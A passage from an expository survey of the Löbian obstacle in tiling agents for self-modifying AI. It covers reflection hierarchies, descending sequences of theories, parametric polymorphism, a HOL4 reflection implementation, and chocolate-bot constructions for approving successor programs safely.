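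The number of generations also depends on how much strength each one uses up, and smaller steps are possible. *Slow Reflection* (Freund 2016) studies a restricted notion of proof, in which a proof that uses more complex induction counts only when paired with the value of an extremely fast-growing function. The claim that PA is consistent in this restricted sense is weaker than the usual consistency claim. The paper shows that repeating the weaker claim gives a hierarchy of exactly ε0 stages between PA and PA with the axiom "PA is consistent". A chain could in principle take many small steps where the ordinary hierarchy takes one. But its agents would have to compute the function's values before acting on their proofs, and these values soon become too large for any computer.

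### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

Logicians studied such hierarchies before anyone applied them to agents. In 1939 Alan Turing described theories that grow by repeated reflection, calling them ordinal logics. He wanted to know whether enough repetition could overcome the incompleteness Gödel had found, so that every truth of arithmetic would be provable at some level.

Turing found that, with local reflection, every true Π1 statement has a proof at level ω+1 (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024, *Feferman's completeness theorem*). This result is weaker than it looks because a theory's axioms have to come from a program, and the program needs a finite description, or notation, for the theory's level. Many notations denote the same ordinal, and the theory's theorems depend on which one the program uses.

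Any true Π1 statement, "for every n, P(n)", can be proved by choosing a suitable notation for the levels. The notation lists levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, but checks P(n) along the way. If P ever fails, the notation inserts the level just above the whole list into the list itself. The theory for the list would then contain its own soundness schema, and so would be inconsistent. The theory one level up asserts that the theory for the list is sound, so it proves that P never fails.

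Since the statement is true, P never fails and the notation does denote ω+1. But nobody can know the notation is valid without already knowing the statement is true. The proof gives no new information, because whoever chose the notation built the answer into it.

Turing conjectured that local reflection would eventually reach every truth of arithmetic. Feferman refuted this in 1962, but proved that uniform reflection does reach them all, given suitable notations. Pakhomov and colleagues show that levels below ω^ω are enough. A level's number alone is therefore a poor measure of a theory's strength, although it works for natural notation systems, such as the sums and powers of ω in Goodstein's proof.

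No program can recognize exactly which notations denote ordinals, and no formula of arithmetic can define them. Feferman found complete paths, which are routes up through the notations that reach every arithmetical truth. But even definitions much more powerful than those of arithmetic cannot specify such a path, and *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) agrees with Feferman that the results have limited significance for what anyone can know.

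An agent's designers face the same limit when they choose its first theory. They can write a notation for a very high level, but they need an independent reason to believe that it denotes an ordinal. If it does not, the resulting theory may be inconsistent.

### Starting with a very long telomere

One response to the Löbian obstacle is to accept that each generation loses proof strength and to start with enough for many generations. The early LessWrong post that reported Yudkowsky's telomere comparison considers this option. The designers might add a few consistency statements to PA, which would allow a few rewrites. They might instead add an infinite list of these statements, so that the first agent can decide how much strength its successor needs. With several such lists, the agents could put off that decision for a few generations.

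Simple arithmetic supports the proposal. Suppose an agent uses up one level at every decision, because even leaving its code unchanged produces a successor that it has to approve. At a billion decisions a second for ten billion years, it would use about 3 × 10²⁶ levels, so a chain that started at T+10²⁷ would still have about two-thirds of its levels left. Building many successors at once does not use up levels any faster, since a parent can build any number of them at the level below its own.

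According to the post, a minor objection is that each new axiom has to describe the whole system so far, which could make a long telomere very complicated. Pakhomov and colleagues' work supports treating this as minor, because they define the axioms of all the levels with a single formula that refers to itself by number, so a description of T+10²⁷ is hardly longer than one of T+7.

If the supply did run out, the last agent would decline to build a successor it could not approve, so the result would be stagnation rather than disaster. One reader of the 2013 draft argued that the first agent might avoid even stagnation, because an agent that judges a successor by its consequences should consider the successor's descendants and so anticipate the shortening. But the reader could not say what kind of successor such an agent would build instead.

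A long telomere also requires someone to trust the theory at the top. If T is sound, then T+1 is sound, and so is every later level with a genuine ordinal for its notation. Consistency alone is not enough, because higher levels can make an existing error in the axioms much worse. For example, PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but it proves that it can itself derive a contradiction. Adding its soundness schema turns that into an actual contradiction, so the first level above it is inconsistent.

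Fallenstein and Soares start from ZFC and show that every finite level of the hierarchy is consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. ZFC cannot prove that one exists, so the designers must rely on an assumption stronger than the theory they began with. The problem is milder for a hierarchy built on PA, because ZFC proves that PA+n is sound for every n. A designer who accepts ordinary mathematics can therefore trust PA+10²⁷.

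The post's main objection would remain even if everyone trusted the first theory. People seem able to reason about changing themselves without using up a supply of axioms, and it is unclear whether an agent with a long telomere could ever justify becoming a system that reasons that way. If designers don't know how it might do so, they would find it hard to predict what the agent would become. Fallenstein and Soares also think the approach "does not seem particularly satisfactory", though they hope it may lead to better ideas.

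A chain that starts at T+10²⁷ will not run out of proof strength in practice, but the objection about self-endorsement applies to it as much as to one that starts at T+7. The designers trust the first agent because they believe that T+n is sound for every n. An agent at T+10²⁷ can prove that T+n is sound for each n below 10²⁷, but not for its own level, so it cannot accept the general argument that persuaded its designers to build it.

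## Infinite sequences of theories that each trust the next

A chain of agents that steps down through the ordinal hierarchy must end, because no sequence of ordinals descends forever. But a successor's theory does not have to come from that hierarchy. There might be an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. An agent using T₀ could then build a successor using T₁, which could build one using T₂, and so on forever.

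Here, one theory trusts another if it proves the other's soundness schema. In an infinite sequence of theories that each trust the next, each theory would still be weaker than the one before. The hope is that strength could keep falling forever, as the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … keep falling without reaching 0.

### Trust without conditions

The obvious way to build the sequence is to let each Uₙ consist of PA and the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁. The diagonal lemma, which is also used to prove Löb's theorem, lets a single formula define all these theories at once. None of them has axioms about itself, so Löb's theorem does not seem to apply.

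They are all inconsistent anyway. Let φ be the statement "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent", and suppose for the moment that PA proves φ. Then:

1. Uₙ contains PA, so it proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, from its soundness axiom for 0 = 1.
3. So Uₙ is inconsistent, whatever n is, and φ is true.

These steps can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, and since PA is sound, φ is true.

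The sequence fails because its theories have the same definition apart from the number n. Anything PA proves about all of them, it also proves about the next one, so a proof can always move from one theory to the next. Trusting the next theory is therefore no safer than trusting one's own. Weaker axioms would not help, because the argument uses only the consistency of Uₙ₊₁.

The forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* tries a similar descent with truth in place of provability. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences, so the post adds an infinite family of truth predicates, each covering sentences that mention only later predicates. This resembles Yablo's paradox, an infinite list in which every sentence reads "All the later sentences are untrue." Each truth predicate also allows a proof that the next theory is sound, so the construction leads back to the sequence above.

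### Herreshoff's condition

Herreshoff's repair, which appeared in the 2013 draft with Yudkowsky, makes the trust conditional on a calculation. It uses ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The theory Hₙ consists of PA and, for each formula φ(x), the axiom:

- If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every x, if Hₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

PA can decide whether a particular number encodes such a proof. If ZF is consistent, no number does. H₀ therefore proves that 0 does not encode one, and from this it derives the whole soundness schema for H₁. In the same way, H₁ uses the number 1 to derive the schema for H₂, and so on.

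But PA cannot prove that every number passes, because that would prove ZF consistent. So PA cannot prove the general claim that each theory in the sequence trusts the next. The argument against the unconditional sequence needed that claim at its second step, so it does not work here.

We can show that the new theories are consistent by reasoning in ZF and supposing that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. The condition fails for Hₙ, so its extra axioms have no effect and it is equivalent to PA. Hₙ₋₁ trusts Hₙ, so it is equivalent to PA+1. In the same way, Hₙ₋₂ is equivalent to PA+2, and H₀ to PA+n. ZF proves that all these theories are sound, so H₀ is consistent.

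This shows that ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then H₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if H₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If H₀ were inconsistent, ZF would prove that it is, since the derivation of a contradiction can be checked line by line. ZF would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, H₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because each Hₙ proves that Hₙ₊₁ is consistent. If Hₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Hₙ would prove that as well, and so would itself be inconsistent.

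Logicians already had a sequence of this kind. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Albert Visser with one from 1988. In their version of his proof, the trust also ends if a contradiction in ZF is found.

Each rewrite lowers the proof-theoretic ordinal in the hierarchy built on PA, but in Herreshoff's sequence the ordinal eventually stops falling. Because Hₙ trusts Hₙ₊₁, it proves everything that Hₙ₊₁ proves, so by any reasonable measure its ordinal is at least as large as that of Hₙ₊₁. Ordinals cannot fall forever, so from some point on all the theories share one ordinal. An agent that starts beyond that point in the sequence never loses strength by this measure, although every generation still loses at least one theorem, the consistency of its successor's theory.

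However, every theory in the sequence proves a falsehood, namely that ZF is inconsistent. The proof uses Löb's theorem again. Let φ now be "every Hₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves φ. Then Hₙ proves that Hₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent. If n does not encode a contradiction in ZF, Hₙ trusts Hₙ₊₁ and so proves that ZF is inconsistent. If n does encode one, this can be verified in Hₙ, which therefore also proves that ZF is inconsistent. So φ holds if PA proves it. Since PA can carry out this argument, Löb's theorem implies that PA proves φ, and therefore φ is true.

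H₀ thus proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF, but it can also prove, for any particular number, that the number does not encode one. In the consistency proof, H₀ was PA+n for an n that does not exist. H₀ in effect describes itself as a finite telomere longer than any particular number.

No calculation will refute this false theorem, but an agent can still act on it. Suppose an agent using H₀ has the goal that the two registers contain a good pair at some time. One program searches for a contradiction in ZF and writes 2 and 6 to the registers once it finds one. The agent can prove that this program achieves the goal, but if ZF is consistent, the program never writes anything.

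### A sound sequence for a narrower kind of trust

The false theorem arises when Hₙ infers "ZF is inconsistent" from "Hₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent". The inferred statement is a claim that a number of a certain kind exists, whereas a Π1 statement is a claim that every number passes some check. A theory that trusted the next one only about Π1 statements could not make this inference.

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a sequence with this narrower kind of trust, found with Paul Christiano. It came out of a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, and is among the notes listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). Each theory Fₙ consists of PA and a single extra axiom:

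- If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent.

As before, Fₙ can check n, so it proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent. The consistency proof is also much the same. If ZFC were inconsistent, some Fₙ would be equivalent to PA, the theory before it would be equivalent to PA with the axiom "PA is consistent", and so on back to F₀. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent.

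These theories are also sound. Fₙ adds only one axiom to PA, that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent if n passes the check. Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, so this axiom is true, and a theory whose axioms are all true proves only truths. This argument does not work for Herreshoff's axioms, because they require Hₙ₊₁ to be right about every statement, and Hₙ₊₁ is wrong about ZF.

Consistency is enough for trust about Π1 statements. Suppose Fₙ₊₁ proved a false statement of the form "for every number m, P(m)". Then P(k) would fail for some k, and PA could prove this by computation. Since Fₙ₊₁ contains PA, it would prove both P(k) and its negation, making it inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in Fₙ, which also proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Fₙ proves that every Π1 statement provable in Fₙ₊₁ is true.

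This fills the gap in the two-register example. Let agent A use F₀ and its successor B use F₁. A needs to know that any pair B proves to be good really is good. If F₁ proved that a bad pair, such as 3 and 5, was good, PA would refute it by multiplication, so F₁ would be inconsistent. A can prove that F₁ is consistent, so it can approve B without predicting which pair B will write. B can approve a successor using F₂ in the same way.

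If B uses lemmas that are not Π1 to prove a Π1 conclusion, A can accept the conclusion without accepting the lemmas.

The ordinals stabilize here for the same reason as in Herreshoff's sequence. Fallenstein conjectured, without checking, that all the theories have PA's ordinal, ε0. This holds at least when strength is measured by how fast a function can grow while the theory still proves that it has a value for every input, because each Fₙ is PA plus one true Π1 axiom, and such axioms do not raise that limit. The chain's strength therefore stays constant but modest, and none of its agents can prove Goodstein's theorem.

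Trusting the sequence still requires believing that ZFC is consistent, but a variant that checks F₀ itself instead of ZFC requires a weaker assumption. If F₀ in this variant were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to one of the theories obtained by starting with PA and repeatedly adding the statement that the theory so far is consistent. Anyone who accepts that all those theories are consistent can therefore accept the whole sequence.

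In the original version, even ZFC cannot prove that the trust continues through every generation. If ZFC were inconsistent, the chain would break at the first n that encodes a contradiction, because Fₙ would then be no stronger than PA and could not prove Fₙ₊₁ consistent. A proof that the chain never breaks would therefore prove ZFC consistent. So each agent can approve its successor, but an agent using F₀ cannot follow its designers' argument that the approvals will continue forever. The self-endorsement objection to long telomeres also applies here, although the number of generations is now unlimited. Each successor also uses a slightly different theory from its parent. A proposal called parametric polymorphism tries to keep one theory throughout.

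### Goals that need only this kind of trust

To approve a successor, an agent must be able to trust a proof of "if the successor does b, then G", where G is the goal. If a computation can settle whether the successor does b, and G is a Π1 statement, the conditional is also Π1.

Many safety goals have this Π1 form. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", which can be written as "for every time t, the world is not destroyed before t". A computation can check each case if the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen before t. The goal "no wrong pair ever appears in the registers" is Π1 for the same reason.

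By contrast, no finite stretch of failure can refute a goal that something should happen at some unspecified time, such as "the registers contain a good pair at some time", because a suitable time could still exist later. Adding a deadline makes the goal refutable, because an hour of observation can settle whether the registers contain a good pair within the hour. Similarly, "this program finishes on every input n" is not Π1, but it becomes Π1 if we add "within n² steps".

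Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare expected utilities. The utility at each future time step lies between 0 and 1 and is weighted by a discount factor, and the weights must have a finite sum. An agent considering an action must prove that the action's discounted sum of utilities is at least as large as that of its fallback policy.

Both sums are infinite, so the agent cannot compare them by adding up all their terms, but it can bound them after finitely many steps. The action's sum is at most what it has earned so far plus the total weight of the remaining steps, as if each had utility 1. The fallback's sum is at least what it has earned so far. The action is at least as good as the fallback exactly when, for every pair of times T and T′, the action's upper bound at T is no smaller than the fallback's lower bound at T′. If the action's sum were smaller, its upper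 bound would fall below the fallback's lower bound for large enough T and T′.

If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a fallback with utility 1/2 at every step has a total of 1/2. Consider an action that earns nothing in the first two steps and has utility 1 from then on. After two steps it can still reach at most 1/4, while the fallback has already earned 3/8, so two steps are enough to reject it. An action that earns nothing in the first step and has utility 1 from then on has a total of 1/2, the same as the fallback, and no choice of T and T′ is enough to reject it.

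Each of these comparisons is a finite calculation if the utilities, the weights and the total weight are computable fractions. The claim that the action is at least as good as the fallback is then a Π1 statement, and an agent using Fₙ can trust a successor's proof of it in Fₙ₊₁. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that such an agent can justify an indefinite sequence of rewrites, though they only sketch the full argument. The method does not cover an agent that wants an event to happen but does not care when, because equal weights for all future times would have an infinite total.

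### Which kinds of trust can continue forever

Haim Gaifman asked whether there is a computable sequence of consistent theories in which each theory proves the next consistent. Łełyk and Walsh report that Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that there is such a sequence of sound theories containing PA. They also showed that if PA proves the general statement that each theory in a computable sequence proves the next consistent, then the theories cannot all be consistent.

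Fallenstein's sequence is thus an example of something logicians already knew to be possible. The argument against the unconditional sequence proves the second part, because it needed only that general claim. Any endless computable chain must therefore keep PA from proving that the trust always holds, as Herreshoff and Fallenstein's added conditions do.

Later work examines sequences in which each theory must trust the next about more than Π1 statements. The table covers only sequences in which every theory is itself right about the kind of statement in question.

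| Kind of statement | Example | Can a computable sequence go on forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Π1: for every n, P(n) | No wrong pair ever appears | Yes, even with sound theories |
| Π2: for every m there is an n | Every request eventually gets a reply | Yes, though the theories in the known example include a falsehood |
| Π3: for every k there is an m such that, for every n, … | Every machine eventually stops failing for good | No |
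| Π11: for every set of numbers, … | A given ordering has no infinite descent | No, and dropping computability does not help |

Fallenstein's theories cannot provide trust about Π2 statements, because no Fₙ can prove Goodstein's theorem, which is equivalent to the claim that every Π2 statement provable in PA is true. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh construct a different sequence, starting from elementary arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA. The nth theory adds a false axiom with two parts. The first is that a certain sound fragment of PA proves a false statement of the form "some number passes this check". The second is that elementary arithmetic remains sound for Π2 statements through p − n rounds of added trust, where p is the number of the faulty proof.

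No such proof exists, so the theories can rule out every particular number as a value for p. Each theory can therefore subtract 1 from the remaining rounds without the countdown ever reaching 0. As in Herreshoff's sequence, the chain counts down from a number that doesn't exist. Here, however, the falsehood has no false Π2 consequences. An agent using these theories would hold a false belief about arithmetic, but it would still be right whenever it proved that every request eventually gets a reply.

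For Π3 statements this no longer works. Pakhomov and Walsh suppose that a computable sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … exists and then remove T₀, which leaves a sequence of the same kind. Each remaining theory still proves that the next one is right about Π3 statements, and this fact is a Π2 statement because it says that for every theory there is a proof. A theory that is right about Π3 statements cannot refute a true Π2 statement, so T₀ is consistent with the claim that the shorter sequence works. T₀ also proves that T₁, the new first theory, is right about Π3 statements. Elementary arithmetic together with the claim "such a sequence exists" can formalize this argument and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, this combined theory must be inconsistent, so no such sequence exists.

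Fallenstein's sequence avoids the argument because F₀ proves only that F₁ is consistent, and the argument can be repeated from F₁ only if F₁ is also sound for Π3 statements. Herreshoff's sequence avoids it because its theories prove a false statement about ZF. The theorem also shows that no different condition could have made Herreshoff's theories sound. The full soundness schema covers Π3 statements, so a computable sequence of theories that each fully trust the next must include some that prove falsehoods.

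Łełyk and Walsh consider sequences that no program can list. Some endless descents then become possible, even for Π3 statements, if each theory only has to prove that any theory fitting a certain uncomputable description of the next one is reliable. This is of little use to a parent that has its successor's code. They find that the descent is still impossible for a wide class of uncomputable sequences when each theory must prove the next one reliable directly from the program that lists the next theory's axioms, and must also prove that some theory fits the description.

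Π11 statements can quantify over all sets of natural numbers. They include every statement of arithmetic, as well as claims that an ordering has no infinite descent. Pakhomov and Walsh work over ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that proves the same statements of arithmetic as PA. They show that there is no infinite sequence of theories containing ACA₀ in which each proves no false Π11 statements and proves that the next doesn't either. The proof again removes the first theory. Π11 statements can refer to sequences of theories as sets, so the result holds whether or not a program can list the sequence.

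Every such theory therefore has a reflection rank, an ordinal that limits how long a chain can continue from it. A theory has rank 0 if there is no theory of this kind whose Π11 theorems it can prove are all true. Otherwise, its rank is the smallest ordinal above the ranks of all the theories for which it can prove this. For theories above a certain strength, the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal. *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2021) later gave a simpler proof of this result.

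Adding trust about Π¹₁ statements to ACA₀ seven times gives a theory with reflection rank 7 and proof-theoretic ordinal ε₇. In the ordinal hierarchy, seven levels allowed seven rewrites, but that left open whether choosing successors from outside the hierarchy could allow more. The reflection rank rules this out for trust about Π¹₁ statements, so the chain can have at most seven rewrites however each parent chooses its successor's theory.

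## Keeping one theory by changing what must be proved

In all the chains described so far, each agent uses a different theory from its parent, even when the number of rewrites has no limit. Other proposals keep the theory fixed and change what a parent must prove about its successor. The parent proves something slightly weaker than the claim that whatever the successor proves is true, but still strong enough to allow a handover.

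### Trust that costs one step

The best known of these proposals is Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, named after the programming technique of writing one piece of code that works for many types of input. It adds a symbol κ (kappa) to the language of PA. The symbol stands for a natural number, but no axiom specifies which one. The resulting theory, here called K, consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom:

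- If κ > 0 and K proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

For example, if K proves "no wrong pair appears in the next κ steps", an agent using K may conclude, provided κ > 0, that no wrong pair appears in the next κ − 1 steps. This lets an agent using K trust K's own proofs, but each use of that trust lowers κ by one.

A theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent, and K looks dangerously similar. An induction on the value of κ shows that K is nevertheless sound:

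- If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, because their condition fails. The other axioms are those of PA, so every theorem of K is true when κ is 0.
- Suppose every theorem of K is true when κ is k, and now let κ be k + 1. Each new axiom then claims that if K proves φ, φ is true for the value k, which is what we supposed. So the axioms are true when κ is k + 1, and so are the theorems.

Every theorem of K is therefore true whatever number κ stands for.

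Löb's argument breaks down at line 7 of the ten-line proof. Let φ be a statement that doesn't mention κ. Self-trust is now conditional, so line 7 becomes "if κ > 0, then □L → φ", and line 8 becomes "if κ > 0, then L". Line 9 needs a proof of L itself, but K has only proved the conditional. K cannot remove the condition by proving κ > 0, because that is false when κ is 0. Parametric polymorphism keeps the self-referential sentence and all three facts about provability, but weakens the assumption □φ → φ.

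### One handover

Let Safe(t, n) mean that no wrong pair appears in the registers during the n steps starting at step t. An agent using K takes an action at step t only if K proves that the action leads to Safe(t, κ).

Suppose A spends step 5 building B and leaves the registers alone. B acts from step 6 by the same rule, again using K. Write D(b) for "B does b at step 6" and □ for provability in K. If κ is 0, Safe(5, κ) covers no steps and is trivially true. If κ > 0, A reasons as follows:

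1. D(b) → □(D(b) → Safe(6, κ)), from B's code.
2. □(D(b) → Safe(6, κ)) → (D(b) → Safe(6, κ − 1)), from the new axiom. D(b) stays the same because B's behavior doesn't depend on the value of κ.
3. D(b) → Safe(6, κ − 1), from lines 1 and 2.
4. D(b) → Safe(5, κ), because step 5 is safe and so are the κ − 1 steps after it.

If B finds no proof, it does nothing, which is also safe. So A can build B.

A loses one unit of κ by trusting B, but the step that has already passed makes up for it. If κ is 7, A needs seven safe steps and provides the first one itself. B has a proof that covers seven more, and A needs to trust that proof for only six of them. B can use the same argument to build C at step 7, so the chain can continue indefinitely without changing theories.

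Anything the agent proves safe for κ steps is in fact safe forever, because theorems of K are true for every value of κ. For example, suppose an action would put a wrong pair in the registers a thousand steps later. That action is not safe for κ steps if κ is 2,000, so K cannot prove that it is.

### What the designers know about κ

The designers can make that last inference, but the agent cannot. The designers know that K is sound for every value of κ, while the agent cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0.

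Adding κ > 0 as an axiom fails in the same way as adding the soundness schema. The enlarged theory is inconsistent if its self-trust axioms cover the new axiom, and if they don't, an agent that uses the new axiom cannot approve a successor that also uses it.

K's self-trust also adds nothing to what the agent can prove about ordinary numbers. If the conclusion of a proof in K doesn't mention κ, replacing κ with 0 throughout turns it into a proof in PA, because the new axioms become trivial. K therefore doesn't help an agent that must show that the registers will stay safe for the next 2,000 steps. The agent can prove "if κ > 0, every Goodstein sequence ends", but it can't prove this without the condition.

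Other values of κ reproduce levels of the ordinal hierarchy. If κ is 1, the new axioms assert the soundness of K with κ set to 0, which is PA, so K is equivalent to PA+1. If κ is 7, K is equivalent to PA+7, and an agent using it trusts its successor only at the level of PA+6. So parametric polymorphism amounts to a finite telomere whose length the agents don't know. K stays the same, but each agent trusts its successor only at one level below its own.

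Fallenstein's note *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism* (2013) discusses a loss of strength in this approach, though its title limits the claim to one formalization. Bak's *On the Löbian obstacle* includes the note in a survey of MIRI's writing on the problem. Substituting numbers for κ shows how strength can fall even when every agent has the same axioms.

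The agent also cannot rely on a helper within a single step. Suppose at step 5 a second machine reports that K proves "if A writes 2 and 6 now, then Safe(5, κ)". A can conclude only Safe(5, κ − 1). Its rule requires Safe(5, κ), and no time has passed to make up the difference, so A has to go through the proof line by line.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of the 2013 draft, similarly says that the draft's technical methods show the Löbian obstacle can be avoided but only partially address the underlying puzzles about rational agents.

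### An implementation in a proof assistant

Fallenstein later worked on turning this kind of trust into software. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, used the proof assistant HOL4, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which can express general statements about functions and properties as well as individual objects. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the motive for the project was that researchers had done little hands-on work on verification systems that model themselves, and theory alone might give a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie.

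The project uses two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the one that HOL4 runs, and inner HOL is a description of the same logic as data within it. The aim is to infer φ in outer HOL from the fact that inner HOL proves φ. Kumar and collaborators had already shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of it, where a model is a collection of objects that the logic's sentences could be about. Fallenstein and Kumar construct a model in which the sentences of inner HOL have the same meaning as their outer counterparts. If inner HOL proves a sentence, that sentence is true in this model, so its outer counterpart is true as well.

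The program builds this correspondence term by term. Given an expression such as "the number after x", it produces a theorem that the inner expression denotes a copy of the outer value, provided its symbols have the right meanings. It then constructs the model so that nearly all of these conditions can be proved automatically.

By Gödel's theorem, such a model needs an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a collection exists that is large enough to serve as a universe of sets for inner HOL, and they try to make this assumption no stronger than the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Outer HOL uses the assumption to justify trusting inner HOL, but inner HOL cannot use it again to trust a third copy, so this basic version provides one level of a telomere.

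To use the argument repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and implement model polymorphism, a technique described in *Vingean reflection*. The technique is meant for verifying a system that can replace all of itself, including the part that does the replacing, while always keeping some safety property.

According to MIRI, the most important unexpected difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one symbol stand for different things at different types. Fallenstein and Kumar's program handles only the finitely many versions that occur in the statement at hand, and it tags each copied object with its type so that objects of different types never share a copy. MIRI's stated next goal is toy agents that reason this way inside HOL. The 2015 work therefore provides a tool for justifying trust between copies of a logic but does not yet demonstrate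 an agent that rewrites itself.

### A successor that is no closer to losing

The fewer-steps rule gets a similar effect without adding a symbol to the theory. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post by a user called cousin_it, considers a program X that is asked one of two questions. Either it is asked whether it would like some chocolate, or it is given the source code of a program Y and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Saying yes to chocolate stands for behaving safely. X can ask an oracle whether PA proves a given statement, so limits on its proof search don't matter.

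A program that accepts Y only if PA proves that Y is a winner runs into the Löbian obstacle and rejects itself. One might instead let X accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program:

1. If X accepts Y and X is a winner, then Y is a winner, by the definition of winning.
2. So if PA proves that X accepts Y, it also proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".
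3. X accepts Y whenever PA proves that implication. So if PA proves that X accepts Y, then X accepts Y.
4. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that X accepts Y.

Nothing in these steps depends on what Y does, so X would accept a program that refuses chocolate.

The post solves the problem by counting the steps to a loss. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. X always accepts chocolate, and it accepts a program Y only if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then neither can Y. Each step is a generation, not a unit of computation. One reader suggested a program that runs X to the end and then refuses chocolate. This program takes more computation than X but still loses in one step.

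We can show by induction that X is a winner. X can't lose in one step, because it says yes to chocolate. PA is sound, so no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either. X therefore can't lose in two steps, so neither can its successors, and so on.

Löb's theorem no longer makes X accept everything. If X accepts Y and X can't lose within n + 1 steps, then Y can't lose within n steps. The rule requires Y to be safe for as many steps as X, so this guarantee is one step short. The missing step plays the same role as the drop from κ to κ − 1.

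The fewer-steps rule doesn't use □φ → φ, although the designers need PA's soundness to show that X is a winner. X accepts itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner, so the chain can continue indefinitely with PA. But X can only compare its successor's safety with its own, and cannot prove that it is a winner. If PA were inconsistent, X would accept a program that refuses chocolate, so a proof in PA that X is a winner would also prove PA consistent.

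The comparison also prevents the chain from moving to a stronger theory. Suppose Y follows the same rule as X, but with PA+1 in place of PA. PA+1 proves that X is a winner, by the designers' argument. If PA proved that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X, then PA+1 would also prove that Y is a winner, and therefore that PA+1 is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so X rejects Y even though Y is safe.

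A comment on the post describes an alternative rule, under which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts only programs that X accepts. X would therefore have directly accepted every later program in the chain. This makes the safety argument shorter, but no successor can approve a program that its ancestor would reject. According to the comment, at least one program passes the fewer-steps rule but not this one.

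### Proving that safety proofs will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) adapts the chocolate problem and changes the definition of a good program. Under the original definition, a program X is good if every program in every finite chain of successors from X takes the chocolate. Suppose a program accepts a successor Y when a theory T proves that Y is good. If T is sound, the accepting program is good, but the Löbian obstacle keeps T from proving that the program is good.

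Payor's new definition, here called reliably good, has two conditions:

- X takes the chocolate.
- For every successor Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is reliably good.

The definition refers to itself only inside "T proves", so the diagonal lemma gives a formula that satisfies it. The new bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is reliably good.

To accept an identical successor, the bot needs a proof that it is itself reliably good. It takes the chocolate by construction, and the other condition becomes "if T proves that Y is reliably good, then T proves that Y is reliably good", which is trivial. This replaces □φ → φ with □φ → □φ, so the bot can approve an endless chain of successors without giving up any of the facts behind Löb's theorem.

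A commenter objected that a self-referential definition might have many solutions, so that a bot using one would not trust a bot using another. The commenter later withdrew the objection because of an argument from Löb's theorem. If T proves that two solutions agree, then T proves the same programs reliably good under either one, so the solutions do agree. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the solutions agree.

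The new bot accepts the original bot and every successor that the original accepts. But it rejects a bot that accepts Y on a proof that a proof exists. That bot is safe if T is sound, but approving it requires a step from "T proves that T proves φ" to "T proves φ", which again requires T to trust its own proofs. *Working through a small tiling result* calls the solution brittle because it depends on adding a layer of proof exactly where the successor searches for one. Payor credits the idea to a commenter 13 years earlier.

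Payor's tentative explanation is that a proof of fixed length can't show that future proofs of every length can be trusted, but it can show that each new successor will have a safety proof of some length.

The bot's guarantee becomes more indirect with every generation. When the bot accepts Y, it has a proof that Y takes the chocolate. It can conclude only that T proves that Y's successor takes the chocolate, and that T proves that T proves that the next successor does. The designers can remove these layers one at a time because they know that T is sound, but the bot cannot.

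This matters if T is consistent but not sound. Let T be PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". T also proves that T itself is inconsistent, and therefore that T proves every statement. The condition on successors excludes nothing, so the new bot accepts any program that takes the chocolate, even one that accepts every successor. The original bot rejects that program, because T proves that some of its successors refuse chocolate. If the fewer-steps rule uses T instead of PA, it fails in the same way as Payor's bot. T proves that X can lose in two steps, so any Y that takes the chocolate passes the comparison.

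### Acting on what is assertible

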